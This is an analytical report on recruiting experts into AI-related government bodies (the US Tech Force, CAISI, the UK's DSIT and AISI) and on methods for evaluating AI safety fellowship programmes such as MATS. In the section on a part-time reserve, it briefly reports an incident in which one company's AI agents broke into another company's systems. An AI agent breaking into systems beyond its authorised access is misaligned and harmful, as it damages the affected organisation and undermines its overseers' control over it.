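The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to place early-career technologists in federal agencies, usually for two years. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first cohort, perhaps by the end of March 2026, and gave agencies one week to name their contacts for the scheme (OPM, 2025). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood), a paper from a think tank that supports the Trump administration, reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest within a month.

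The table compares OPM's forecasts with the number of people who had started work. The early figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) and FedScoop (2026), and the later ones from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

| Date | Target or forecast | People at work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,000, perhaps by the end of March 2026 | None |
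| Late May 2026 | More than 100 in June, and 300 to 500 by the end of summer | About 10, with 180 to 200 hired |
| June 2026 | No new forecast | About 60 |
| 17 November 2026 | 1,000, with no date | About 500 |

By November, the Tech Force had filled half of its 1,000 places, and OPM insists that it will fill the rest. It added roughly 90 people a month between June and November. At that rate it would reach its goal in about May 2027, more than a year after the first target date. It is already larger than earlier schemes. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, took 70 in 2024.

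OPM found plenty of candidates for the Tech Force, but agencies were slow to bring them in. In early June, when about 60 people were at work, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) that 911 candidates had passed their assessments and were available immediately. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies weren't used to hiring from a central list, and that some personnel offices were unsure whether they had to give priority to laid-off federal employees, though they did not have to. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about how long it takes to bring people in after hiring them. FedScoop reports that an official at another agency was temporarily put on leave after posting that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult.

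The Tech Force also needs experienced managers, whom OPM planned to borrow from about 40 partner companies. By late May it had hired at least 180 fellows, but only three or four managers were in the process of joining. Some fellows join teams that already have a manager, but many were due to work in separate Tech Force teams. A recent graduate in a team without an experienced engineer may not get much useful work done.

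Even if Tech Force filled all its places, it would do little for AI safety, because most of its projects modernise government computer systems. LawAI argues that testing advanced AI models would fit the scheme's purpose and might attract stronger applicants. Kupor plans to recruit for particular departments, as OPM already does for NASA, so the Commerce Department could in principle request recruits for CAISI.

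### What the new schemes replace

Almost 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff left the federal government in 2025, many of them because of the administration's own cuts. The 500 people in the Tech Force equal 2.5 per cent of those who left, and a full cohort would equal 5 per cent. The new staff are also much less experienced. Agencies have received applications mainly from recent graduates and people with a few years of work experience.

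The loss of staff goes well beyond technologists. From January 2025 to January 2026, 386,826 people left the federal workforce, according to Fortune (2026), and about 122,000 joined, 55 per cent fewer than in 2024. A new fellow may therefore find that the person who would have explained the work has left.

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which brings established technologists into government for a year, is much smaller. In 2026 it took 17 people and placed them in ten agencies (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*). Two went to NIST, though not necessarily to CAISI (FedScoop, *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*). Agencies propose projects to the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme. GSA then chooses the fellows and assigns them to some of those agencies.

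The 2026 cohort doesn't seem to have stalled. GSA had already matched named people to named offices when it announced the cohort, so there was no large target to miss. Requiring a project proposal also gives some assurance that the agency has a use for the fellow. The programme's weakness is that fellowships can end early even after every place is filled. In February 2025, the administration dismissed short-term and probationary workers, reportedly including some of the fellows.

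The Digital Corps shows how old successes can hide the fact that a scheme has stopped recruiting. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class yet (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but as of May it hadn't taken in a new class since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. The graduates were probably the 70 people from 2024. The start date of a fellowship's last intake is therefore a better sign of whether it is still active than its latest graduation.

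### CAISSI's recruitment

In December 2025, CAISSI, then called CAISI, invited software engineers, AI researchers, and specialists in cybersecurity, biology and measurement to express interest in working with it. It offered federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. By 30 September 2026, all six of its teams were "not hiring at this time".

CAISSI may have stopped hiring simply because it had filled its posts. The teams are small, nine months is long enough to fill them, and any office with a fixed budget has to stop hiring at some point. The date of the notice is also weak evidence of when hiring stopped. NIST updated the careers page soon after the White House told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", so the update may have changed only the wording, and the teams may have stopped hiring months earlier.

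Staff numbers for December and September would settle the question, but neither seems to be public. The budget gives only a rough upper limit on staff. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, while IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the lower figure would pay for at most 40 people and the higher one for at most 60. The real number is probably lower, because CAISI also pays for computing and outside contracts.

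ABC News also reports that people have left the centre, which counts against the innocent explanation that it is simply full. A full office that loses people should normally be hiring again soon, unless it has lost the money or permission to hire. The centre could have replaced them before September, but it would be a coincidence if all six teams were full at the same time.

CAISSI's recruitment clearly did open, and guests can still join the Applied Systems team as NRC research associates, with application rounds in February and August. Without the staff numbers, it is impossible to tell whether the rest of the recruitment stalled or simply finished. Either way, someone who hoped to join another team in autumn 2026 had no open route.

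### Who runs CAISSI

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall took over in April 2026, after the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it as well.

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that everyone had understood Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. If so, the resignation was less surprising than it looked, but CAISI had still lacked a permanent leader since April. An acting director can approve a summer intern, but a university asked to lend a professor for two years will want to hear from someone who expects to be there when the professor returns.

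Control of the centre was shifting at the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that in about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press (in an article carried by ABC News) that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

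Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress test results to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen, but CAISSI had already stopped publishing its findings, which makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss. In June, Republican senator Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop (Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department why the centre no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

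The end of publication may matter more to a guest researcher than the reporting line. A written agreement on publication helps only if the person who signs it has authority over both the centre and its results. In autumn 2026 it wasn't clear who had that authority.

### The British reorganisation

The government reorganised DSIT between the May deadline for its 2026/27 fellowship and the fellowship's start in the autumn. On 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office and the "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". DSIT's science and technology work therefore seems to have joined a larger business department, while the AI minister also works from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

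By early December the government doesn't seem to have announced how many of the 33 advertised placements it had filled, or whether it had moved or cancelled any. This is weak evidence of a stall, because part-time fellows don't usually get a press release, and a team that works on data protection or supercomputers still needs the same expertise after its department is renamed.

The reorganisation could still cause delays. A fellow's agreement may be with a department that has since been restructured, the host team may have moved to another building, and the sponsor may have changed jobs. The university also needs to know who will reimburse it. Asiya Khan's fellowship survived an earlier reorganisation, but the work changed. Fellows waiting to start in autumn 2026 had good reason to ask their hosts to reconfirm the project, budget and supervisor.

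### Departures from AISI

AISI lost two of its most senior technical leaders in 2026, at least as full-time staff. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Jade Leung would give up two full-time roles, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, because of personal circumstances. Leung became vice-chair of AISI and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

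The chief scientist, who had joined AISI from DeepMind in April 2024, also decided to leave after about two years, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research. Neither departure seems to have been a protest. In *Reflections on AISI*, the chief scientist calls AISI "my favourite job to date" and plans to continue as an adviser.

The essay is useful for anyone who has to persuade an expert to work in government. Its author joined expecting to give up technical safety research to advise on policy, believing that the important research needed an AI company's models and computing power. The author now thinks that belief was mistaken. Some work does need full access to the newest models, but the companies' safety teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of approaches, which leaves much for independent researchers to try.

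AISI also gives researchers access to senior officials who want technical advice. Within days of arriving, the author was helping to make the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, technically accurate. At first, about 80 per cent of the job was narrow work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80 per cent was broad advice across most of the institute's research teams.

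Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, complained about rigid procedures. The chief scientist thinks they have become less of an obstacle, because a team that uses its freedom to produce results tends to be given more freedom. Both can be right, since a research director is likely to get exceptions that a junior adviser doesn't. The chief scientist was also recruiting a successor when writing the essay, and so had a reason to describe the job warmly.

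Two senior people who left for personal reasons can't show why others leave. But the chief scientist stayed for two years, as long as the longest secondment a British department can normally approve by itself. A researcher whose family is in California may gladly spend two years in London without wanting a career there. AISI could offer such people a fixed term from the start and plan for a successor, so that the end of the term doesn't come as a loss.

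AISI's own placements seem to have continued. Its researchers were among the mentors for the MATS programme that starts in January 2027. A small placement scheme is at risk if a departing leader was also its main supporter, or the only person who could supervise a certain kind of project.

### How the schemes got into trouble

Funding was a problem even where a government clearly wanted the recruits. OPM recruits for the Tech Force, but each agency has to pay its own fellows $150,000 to $200,000 a year, and the agencies had set their budgets before the scheme existed. If CAISI took ten fellows at that rate, their salaries would take up 15 to 20 per cent of its $10 million budget. The older Presidential Management Fellows programme also recruited centrally while agencies paid the fellows, and it charged agencies an extra $8,000 per hire. LawAI reports that over the programme's last ten years,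 about half of its finalists never got a federal job.

Salvador and colleagues suggest that Congress give OPM $50 million to pay a third of each Tech Force salary. That would be just enough for 1,000 fellows earning $150,000 each, but not if they earned $200,000. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million for CAISSI in July 2026 but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the centre would need. Democrats on the committee were also sympathetic, so the money may still come.

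A scheme may stall because no one feels responsible for filling its places, even if every agency has a contact. OPM asked agencies for contacts in December 2025. Six months later, Kupor asked them to name a "senior accountable owner" and someone to run the process, and to set targets for interviews and offers. The second request suggests that a contact wasn't enough. A contact can pass on a list of candidates without anyone having to interview them. Agencies could also pursue the same candidates. LawAI suggested that OPM match people to agencies instead, possibly with a procedure like the one that assigns new doctors to hospitals.

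Hiring freezes tend to affect new hires much more than secondees. A newcomer who needs a federal appointment can't start until the freeze ends, and short-term staff are usually the easiest to dismiss. A secondee who stays on a university's payroll may not need an appointment, and can return to the university if the host ends the placement. A fellow who gave up a lease and another job offer doesn't have that option.

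A new leader or mission can make a placement pointless without cancelling it. Suppose a university lends CAISI a researcher to publish comparisons of American and Chinese models, and the centre then stops publishing. The researcher is still employed but can no longer do the work they came to do. The centre has no statute of its own, so an administration can easily rename it or change its work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* supports a bill that would establish the centre in law, partly because the added stability might help it attract staff. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but couldn't stop a director from resigning or a minister from ignoring its results.

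Some schemes offer no way to stay. The Digital Corps aimed to move its fellows into permanent jobs, but the Tech Force doesn't necessarily expect people to remain after two years. LawAI recommends letting fellows who finish apply for federal jobs for up to three years without competing against the public, a right that former Peace Corps volunteers already have. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill from November 2026 that would also speed up the move into permanent jobs. Either change would remove a legal obstacle, but the agency would still need a vacancy and the money to fill it.

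| Cause | Early sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No budget line | The announcement gives a number of places but not who pays for them | Each host confirms a full year's salary in writing before applications open |
| No named owner | Applicants get replies only from a shared mailbox, and offices refer them to one another | One official has a monthly target for people at work and reports to the head of the agency |
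| Hiring freeze | The host stops replacing people who leave, or makes offers without start dates | Use secondees where the rules allow, and have an outside funder ready to pay stranded newcomers for the remaining months |
| Change of leader or mission | An acting director stays for months, or the host stops publishing | A permanent official signs an agreement that names the work, and the person may leave early if the work changes |
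| No post to move into | The host can't say where its last fellows went | The host decides halfway through whether it will have a vacancy, and gives the fellow time to look elsewhere |

A scheme can survive one of these problems and still fail because of a later one. The Tech Force found most of its first 500 people despite weak funding arrangements, but it won't be clear until 2028 whether many of them can stay. Organisers should therefore check for these problems again after launch, especially after an election or a change of minister.

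### A reserve of part-time experts

In March 2026, Salvador and colleagues proposed a different way to get experts into government. Members of a "Tech Force Reserve" would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, under an existing legal category called special government employees. Congress would give the Pentagon $100 million for a pilot, to cover pay and security clearances, but the Pentagon could begin a smaller version under its existing powers.

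The argument for a reserve is that full-time government service is too great a sacrifice for the people who know AI best. They have to give up most of their income for a year or two and often sell their shares, and they may return to find that the field has moved on. A reserve would let them keep their careers and give a government institute more expertise than it could afford to employ all year. For example, an institute might need a specialist in biological risks only for the six weeks before a major model release.

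A reserve could also keep former staff involved. AISI already does something like this informally, since both Leung and the chief scientist are to continue in smaller roles. They know how the institute works, so they may get as much done in a few days as a newcomer would in several weeks.

The main weakness is that reservists keep working for their employers. Someone who works at an AI company in March and tests its rivals' models in April has the same conflict of interest as a secondee, and carries information in both directions more often. A reserve for AI testing would have to recruit mainly from universities, security companies and former staff, or keep AI company employees away from confidential models. Either way, it would miss some of the people it was meant to attract. Salvador and colleagues had in mind a reserve that would help the Pentagon adopt AI, where the conflict is mostly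 about which company's products to buy.

Reservists may also be unavailable when the government needs them most. If one company's AI agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face in July 2026, the government will want specialists in the same week that their employers do. A military reserve can order its members to report for duty, but a person with a part-time contract can usually say no. The institute also needs enough permanent staff to brief the reservists, check their work and remember it, so a reserve does little to help an office that has already lost its own experts.

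The Pentagon's proposed pilot would cost ten times CAISSI's annual budget, but a testing institute could learn a good deal from a much smaller pilot. It could sign up ten people without ties to AI companies, get their security clearances in advance because these take months, and reserve 20 days a year from each person. The total of 200 days is slightly less than one full-time post. The institute should call them in for at least one practice exercise in the first year to find out how many come.

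## Measuring whether a scheme worked

Organisers can easily count the people who finish a placement, and many also report how many alumni now work in the field. But neither number shows what would have happened without the scheme, and a job rate is the wrong measure for some kinds of placement.

### What to count

An internship or newcomers' fellowship is meant to get people into the field, so organisers should judge it by how many participants have jobs there about eighteen months later. If they count too early, they will include people who have only moved to another placement. Of the 647 people in Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 72 did another fellowship afterwards.

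A secondment would fail by this measure even when it went to plan, because the secondee returns to their old job. Secondments should be judged by which of the host's decisions improved and what the host's staff can now do without help. If AISI borrows a specialist to build a test, someone should check six months after the specialist leaves whether the permanent staff still run it and can adapt it to a new model.

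A residency should produce research that people outside the host use. Organisers should also count how many residents are guiding newcomers a year or two later, because the field is short of supervisors.

### What programmes for newcomers report

| Alumni | Share in the field | Number and date | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, before 2025 | 80 per cent, and 10 per cent founded organisations | Not given | Not given |
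| MATS, first four programmes | 78 per cent | 72 respondents, early to mid-2024 | 46 per cent |
| LASR Labs, earlier cohorts | 90 per cent | Not given | Not given |
| Nine fellowships, Clay's comparison | About 80 per cent | 647 LinkedIn profiles, undated | Not a survey |

The first row comes from Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which repeats MATS's figures without giving the number of alumni they cover. The second comes from *MATS alumni impact analysis*. Its survey received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent, so there were about 157 alumni. About 56 of those who replied were doing alignment research. The true share was therefore between 36 per cent, if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing so, and 90 per cent, if all of them were. MATS was also looking up where each alumnus worked. If the later figure of 80 per cent is based on that search, it is more reliable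 than the survey figure.

The result also depends on what counts as working in the field. The 78 per cent includes 29 per cent who were doing independent research. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61 per cent of a cohort of 36 were working full time on AI safety within five months. But only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations, 33 per cent were doing independent research, and 17 per cent had no job in December 2024.

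A newer MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, but its published results are inconsistent. A table lists 83 to 100 per cent of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the figure in the text beneath it is 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe.

LASR Labs gives its 90 per cent figure in a recruitment post, *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open! Apply by March 30th, 2026!*. The post mentions alumni who do safety research as part of a PhD, but doesn't say whether the figure includes them.

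Clay's comparison covers the most programmes, and Clay acknowledges its weaknesses. It includes only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to list it. Some were still fellows at the time of the comparison. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and decided who worked in AI safety without a formal definition. A third of the profiles came from MATS, so the average is a weaker guide to the smaller programmes. Zurek thinks the true rate across such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80 per cent and could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

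These gaps are typical. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave a response rate for their survey, and one gave the full cost per outcome. ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, with a response rate and a cost per outcome. It aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

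In response to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Those investigations may be good, but other programmes can't learn from them and outsiders can't check them.

### Evaluations of government placements

DSIT doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of the first three cohorts of its fellowship. The brochure for the fourth cohort mentions the earlier cohorts' "success" and quotes three satisfied fellows. According to Civil Service World's *DSIT seeks 25 Britain's 'best and brightest' for one-year secondments*, the department said that earlier fellows had "gone on to shape major government strategies", but there are no public figures to check this against.

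Other departments may not know much more. In *Government and academia* (2026), the Institute for Government says it struggled even to establish how many researchers are on secondment to government. It recommends that departments set up dedicated teams like DSIT's, which could build evaluation into their schemes. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office already reviews its research secondment programme every year and grades the results.

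The most useful public evaluation covers UKRI's policy fellowships, which place academics in government departments and research centres. *Stepping Up* (Morris and Tofts, 2026) draws on focus groups with 32 of the 47 fellows who started in 2023 and with 21 hosts, as well as surveys and the fellows' formal reports to UKRI.

Fellows said they had learned how government works and how to write for officials. One host thought a contractor would have been less useful, because the fellow could see the department's data and attend policy meetings. An earlier fellow's final report helped make the case for a new post, which is good evidence of a lasting effect on the host. But another team considered using consultants instead after its fellowship. Nearly three-quarters of the fellows needed extensions because they had started late, and many thought twelve months with the host was too short anyway.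 Contacts were often easy to lose. One former fellow kept in touch for about six months, until a reorganisation and staff changes left almost nobody they knew.

Morris and Tofts also compared what three fellows said in focus groups with what they wrote in their formal reports. In the focus groups, the fellows said their influence was diffuse and often hard to judge so early, but in the reports they claimed definite contributions to policy. Several fellows admitted adapting their accounts to what the funder expected. Organisers who rely on fellows' own reports will therefore probably overestimate the results.

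The evaluation had no comparison group, so it shows how a secondment can help, but not how much the scheme changed. Other studies don't show this either. *Building bridges between research and policy* (Benson-Egglenton and Flinders, 2025) reports promising effects from the 2021 pilot, which placed 24 researchers for £2.5 million, or about £104,000 each. Makela and Oliver (2025) evaluated a British programme that included policy fellowships. They interviewed 129 people, but only 42 answered their survey, a response rate of 27 per cent. In the United States, Cui and colleagues studied how agencies use IPA assignments and whether the law allows it, but not whether the assignments improved the agencies' work.

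### Why a high job rate isn't enough

Selective programmes choose able, motivated people, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. A British Academy fellowship for mid-career academics has the same problem. Morris and Tofts report that 60 per cent of the former fellows surveyed had since been promoted, but successful mid-career academics are often promoted without a fellowship.

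Asking alumni what the programme changed helps only a little. In the same MATS survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the published figure doesn't separate it from "probably". Alumni also can't know what career they would otherwise have had.

A hypothetical scheme spends £5 million on 100 fellows, and 80 of them enter the field, at a cost of £62,500 per entrant. The organisers then trace the 100 unsuccessful applicants who came closest to getting a place and find that 50 of them entered too. If the fellows would have entered at that same rate without the scheme, it added only 30 people, at about £167,000 each.

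In general, let C be the cost of the scheme, N the number of fellows, p the share who enter the field, and q the share who would have entered without it. The cost per additional entrant is:

C ÷ (N × (p − q))

The result is very sensitive to q, which nobody can observe directly.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional entrants | Cost per additional entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 80 | £62,500 |
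| 40 per cent | 40 | £125,000 |
| 50 per cent | 30 | £167,000 |
| 60 per cent | 20 | £250,000 |
| 70 per cent | 10 | £500,000 |

Near-miss applicants are probably slightly weaker than the fellows, so the fellows' own q is likely to be a little above 50 per cent and the true cost a little above £167,000. With 100 people in each group, the 30-point gap also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the cost could be between about £118,000 and £286,000. With 15 people in each group, roughly the size of a LASR Labs cohort, the margin would be about 32 points, and a 30-point gap could be due to chance.

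Kidd objects that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, whether or not they would have got there eventually. The calculation can include this benefit. If the 50 fellows who would have entered anyway each start a year earlier, the field gains 50 years of work. If the 30 additional entrants stay for five years each, it gains another 150. The scheme has paid £25,000 for each year of work gained, not counting salaries. To make this case, a programme needs to record when people start their first job and compare the dates with those of similar people who didn't take part.

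### If the number of jobs is fixed

Suppose now that employers have exactly 130 jobs for the 100 fellows and the 100 near-miss applicants. Fellows get 80 and the others get 50. Without the scheme, the same 200 people would still have filled 130 jobs, perhaps 65 from each group. The comparison still shows a gap of 30 people, but the field hasn't grown. The scheme has helped 15 fellows get jobs that would otherwise have gone to near-miss applicants.

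The scheme can still be useful if it improves the fellows' work. If training makes each of the 80 fellows 10 per cent more productive, the field gains the equivalent of eight people, at a cost of £625,000 each. Employers may also fill vacancies sooner and spend less time assessing candidates, because programme staff have already seen them work.

Founders are an exception because they create jobs. If one fellow starts an organisation with ten posts, that adds more jobs to the field than the other 99 fellows do. So the 10 per cent of MATS alumni who founded organisations may matter more than the 80 per cent who work in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, would not exist without MATS. That is one founder's judgement, but founders are better placed than most alumni to know.

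How close a scheme is to this fixed-jobs case depends on the role. In junior technical research, where fellows far outnumber openings, most successful fellows probably displace someone. A scheme that trains information-security specialists or research managers is more likely to fill a post that would have stayed empty. Organisers can check by asking each employer, when it hires a fellow, whom it would have hired otherwise. 80,000 Hours comes closest to doing this, according to Thomas-Walters. It noted that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

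### Following near-miss applicants

Most programmes score their applicants, so they already have the data they need for a comparison. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below the score needed for a place. The two groups should be almost equally able, so if the share who later work in the field jumps at that score, the programme probably caused the jump. Analysts can find most people's jobs on LinkedIn without a survey. They should publish their definition of success before looking up the jobs, and whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who got a place.

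Most cohorts are too small for this design, so several programmes would have to pool their data. A pooled study could show whether such fellowships work in general, but not which ones do.

The design also measures the effect on borderline applicants, but organisers may care most about the best ones. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that the top three people in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other twelve together. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. Nobody has tested this. A result for borderline applicants would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

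Some near-miss applicants join another fellowship, and some get into the same one later. About 26 per cent of the applicants for MATS's summer 2026 round had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Comparing accepted applicants with near-misses therefore shows what a fellowship adds over an applicant's next-best option. Analysts should keep everyone in the group the first admissions decision put them in. If they drop the people who got in later, they remove the most successful near-miss applicants and make the programme look better than it is.

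The organisers also face a legal obstacle, because applicants gave their data for a selection decision, not a study of their careers. The organisers may need to ask past applicants for permission or show a legitimate interest in using the data. For future rounds, they can add a separate box to the application form asking for permission to use the data in research.

### Drawing lots

A lottery gives clearer evidence, because chance alone decides who gets a place. It can be limited to borderline applicants. For example, a programme with 100 places could admit its 80 clear favourites and draw lots among the next 40 applicants for the remaining 20 places.

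One round would compare 20 people with 20 others, which leaves a margin of error of about 28 points on a gap like the one above. Five rounds would reduce it to about 13. MATS runs three rounds a year, so it could admit enough people in less than two years, but it would then have to wait for the last of them to find jobs.

Kidd opposes a lottery for MATS. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd fears slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Kidd also thinks the field has only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so no cohort is expendable. Others object that it would be unfair for a top applicant to lose a place by chance.

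These are good objections to a lottery for all the places, but they are much weaker against a lottery for the last few. MATS already makes fewer offers than its mentors would like, so it could draw lots only among applicants whom the same mentor rates equally. The organisers should explain the lottery on the application form. They could also send applicants who lose the draw a letter saying they met the standard, as one reader of the audit suggested.

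### Asking hosts before and after

Neither design suits a secondment well, because the main effects are on the host. Before the secondee arrives, the host should write down which decisions it expects to make, what it currently plans to do, and which tasks its staff can't do. Someone outside the team should ask the same questions at the end of the secondment and again six months later.

Hosts have reasons to rate a secondee generously, particularly if they want another, so it is better to ask them for evidence, such as a draft that changed or a test that staff still run. A change isn't always an improvement, so an outside expert could compare the drafts without knowing which one the secondee had worked on. If the material is confidential, the expert would also need clearance.

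Events outside the placement can also change a decision, as the 2024 general election did for many of the UKRI fellows' projects. Evaluators can allow for this by asking the same questions of teams that requested a secondee and didn't get one. At DSIT, any advertised placements that stay empty would provide a rough comparison, though a team that attracts no suitable applicant may differ in other ways, such as having a vaguer project.

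A host should also ask what else it could have done with the money. Morris and Tofts recommend comparing fellowships with consultants, extra analysts and training for existing officials. A secondee may well improve a department's work and still be worse value than a permanent analyst who stays for five years.

### Tracking people for five years

Some results take years to appear. A newcomer may need four or five years to become a supervisor, and a first job in AI safety may last only a year. Morris and Tofts suggest comparing the careers of fellows with those of rejected applicants who had similar scores, after two, five and ten years.

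Former participants are hard to track over several years because they change jobs and stop answering emails, and those who have left the field are probably the least likely to reply. Public records help, but they contain little about confidential government work. The programme may also have changed so much by the time the results arrive that the results no longer apply to it. A study of fellows who finish in 2027 wouldn't have five-year results until 2032, and people who expect AI to transform research before then see little point in waiting.

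Organisers can meet part of this objection by publishing results after eighteen months and deciding then whether to continue. Evaluation doesn't have to cost much either. UKRI's contract to evaluate its 2023 fellowships was worth £46,555, according to Stotles' *PS25006 Evaluation of the 2023 Policy Fellowships Programme*. That is about 0.6 per cent of the £8 million that 47 fellowships would cost at the basic limit of £170,000 each. Following rejected applicants as well would cost more, and organisers would need to keep those applicants' scores and ask their permission from the start, because both are hard to get five years later.
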